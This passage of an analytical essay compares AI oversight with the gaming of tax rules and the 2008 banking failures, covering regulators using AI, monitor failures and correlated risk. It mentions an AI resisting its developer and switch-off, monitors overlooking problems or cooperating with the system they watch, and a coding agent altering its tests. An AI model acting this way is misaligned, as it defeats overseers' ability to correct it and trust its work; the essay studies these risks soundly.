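Governments have also acted against AI companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let the company restore them within three weeks. Legislation is slower. The Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law, but the government doesn't plan to introduce one until 2027.

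Rules about AI can also be gamed. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly according to how fast each chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions for China just under the limit. The government tightened the rule in 2023, Nvidia designed another chip, and in 2025 the government began requiring a license for that one too. Regulators were again responding to each workaround after a lag of about a year or two, though each version gave Chinese buyers less than Nvidia's best chips did.

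Force works on Nvidia because the company has offices, executives and bank accounts. Against an AI system that resisted its developer, force would mean switching off the computers it ran on. That would be easy if people knew where it was running and could manage without it, but much harder if hospitals and the army relied on it, or if a rival country refused to switch off its copies. For now, force works at least as well on AI companies as it did on banks.

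### When overseers have AI too

These comparisons set an AI system against unaided people, which is unrealistic. Grace points out that as AI improves, people will have better tools too. She imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defense attorneys, with verdicts much the same as before.

Legislators would have some large advantages in such a contest. They could spend six months privately testing a draft law against the best models available, while the gamers would have to wait for the law to be published. A government may also be able to get those models first. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release. A government can also limit what gamers can try, for example by licensing large data centers and forbidding whatever the license doesn't allow, and it can send disputes to a specialist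 tribunal so they don't fill the ordinary courts.

AI might even improve the law. Broad standards such as Britain's anti-abuse rule are hard to game but leave honest people unsure what is allowed. If an AI system could accurately predict how judges would apply a standard, people could ask it before acting and get almost as much certainty as a precise rule would give them.

Gamers would have advantages too. Private firms adopt new technology faster than public agencies. They can study the law, which is public, while keeping their plans to avoid it private. Many laws work only because most people can't afford lawyers who could find ways around them. Fleischer listed transaction costs among the main limits on gaming, and cheap AI advice would reduce some of those costs for everyone at once.

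Timing could help either side. Suppose a draft law contains 1,000 loopholes, and the government's model finds 95% of them before the law passes, leaving 50. A promoter with the same model would probably miss most of those too. Three months later, a promoter with a better model might find half of them, and one might be enough to make him rich. The government would have to run the new model too and amend the law almost immediately, which few legislatures can do.

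Overseers therefore have a good chance of succeeding where the stakes are high and few parties are gaming the rules, as with the developers of the most advanced AI. They have a much worse chance of protecting all of tax law unless they change how they work. Buying a better model won't help an agency that doesn't act on the results, and HMRC already receives reports on offshore accounts that it doesn't systematically match to tax returns.

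When developers use AI to oversee other AI systems, the monitor can fail too. If they reward it for raising few false alarms, it may learn to overlook real problems. If it is a copy of the system it watches, the two may share blind spots or cooperate. Developers can reduce this risk by using monitors with different training and by planting known failures to see whether the monitors catch them. But if people can't judge whether the monitor is right, they still face Christiano's problem of repairs that exceed human reasoning.

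### Failures like tax losses and failures like 2008

The record gives more reason for optimism about some AI failures than others, mainly those whose losses arrive separately rather than together and whose damage can be repaired by someone unaffected.

| AI failure | How the losses arrive | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent alters the tests it is supposed to pass | Customers find and fix separate cases | Tax losses |
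| Small businesses use AI to find tax schemes | Losses add up, perhaps quickly, but the state can raise other taxes | Tax losses |
| An agent breaks into one government website | One agency repairs one site | Tax losses |
| Many utilities use the same agent, which loosens the same safety limits | The grids fail in the same heat wave | 2008 |
| Many companies rely on monitors with the same blind spot | All the monitors miss the same failure | 2008 |
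| People can no longer correct or switch off the systems they depend on | Losses continue, with nobody able to stop them | None |

A failure can move down the table as more people adopt the same model. Suppose one model performs a million tasks a day and fails badly at one in 10,000. If the failures have unrelated causes, there are about 100 every day. If one rare trigger causes them all, the model goes 27 years on average without a bad failure, then fails badly at a million tasks in a day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, as it was for the ten banks.

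Developers will mostly see everyday failures, and they should fix them. But those fixes may not prevent a large failure that has a rare trigger, and a model that seldom fails attracts more users, who then depend on it more. Good oversight of small failures could therefore make a large one worse, just as the calm years before 2008 encouraged banks to trust risk models that had never been tested in a bad year.

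The last row has no real precedent in tax or banking. Ireland in 2010 may come closest, but it could borrow from countries whose governments and central banks were working normally. If people everywhere depended on the same AI systems and could no longer correct them, there might be no unaffected country to ask for help.
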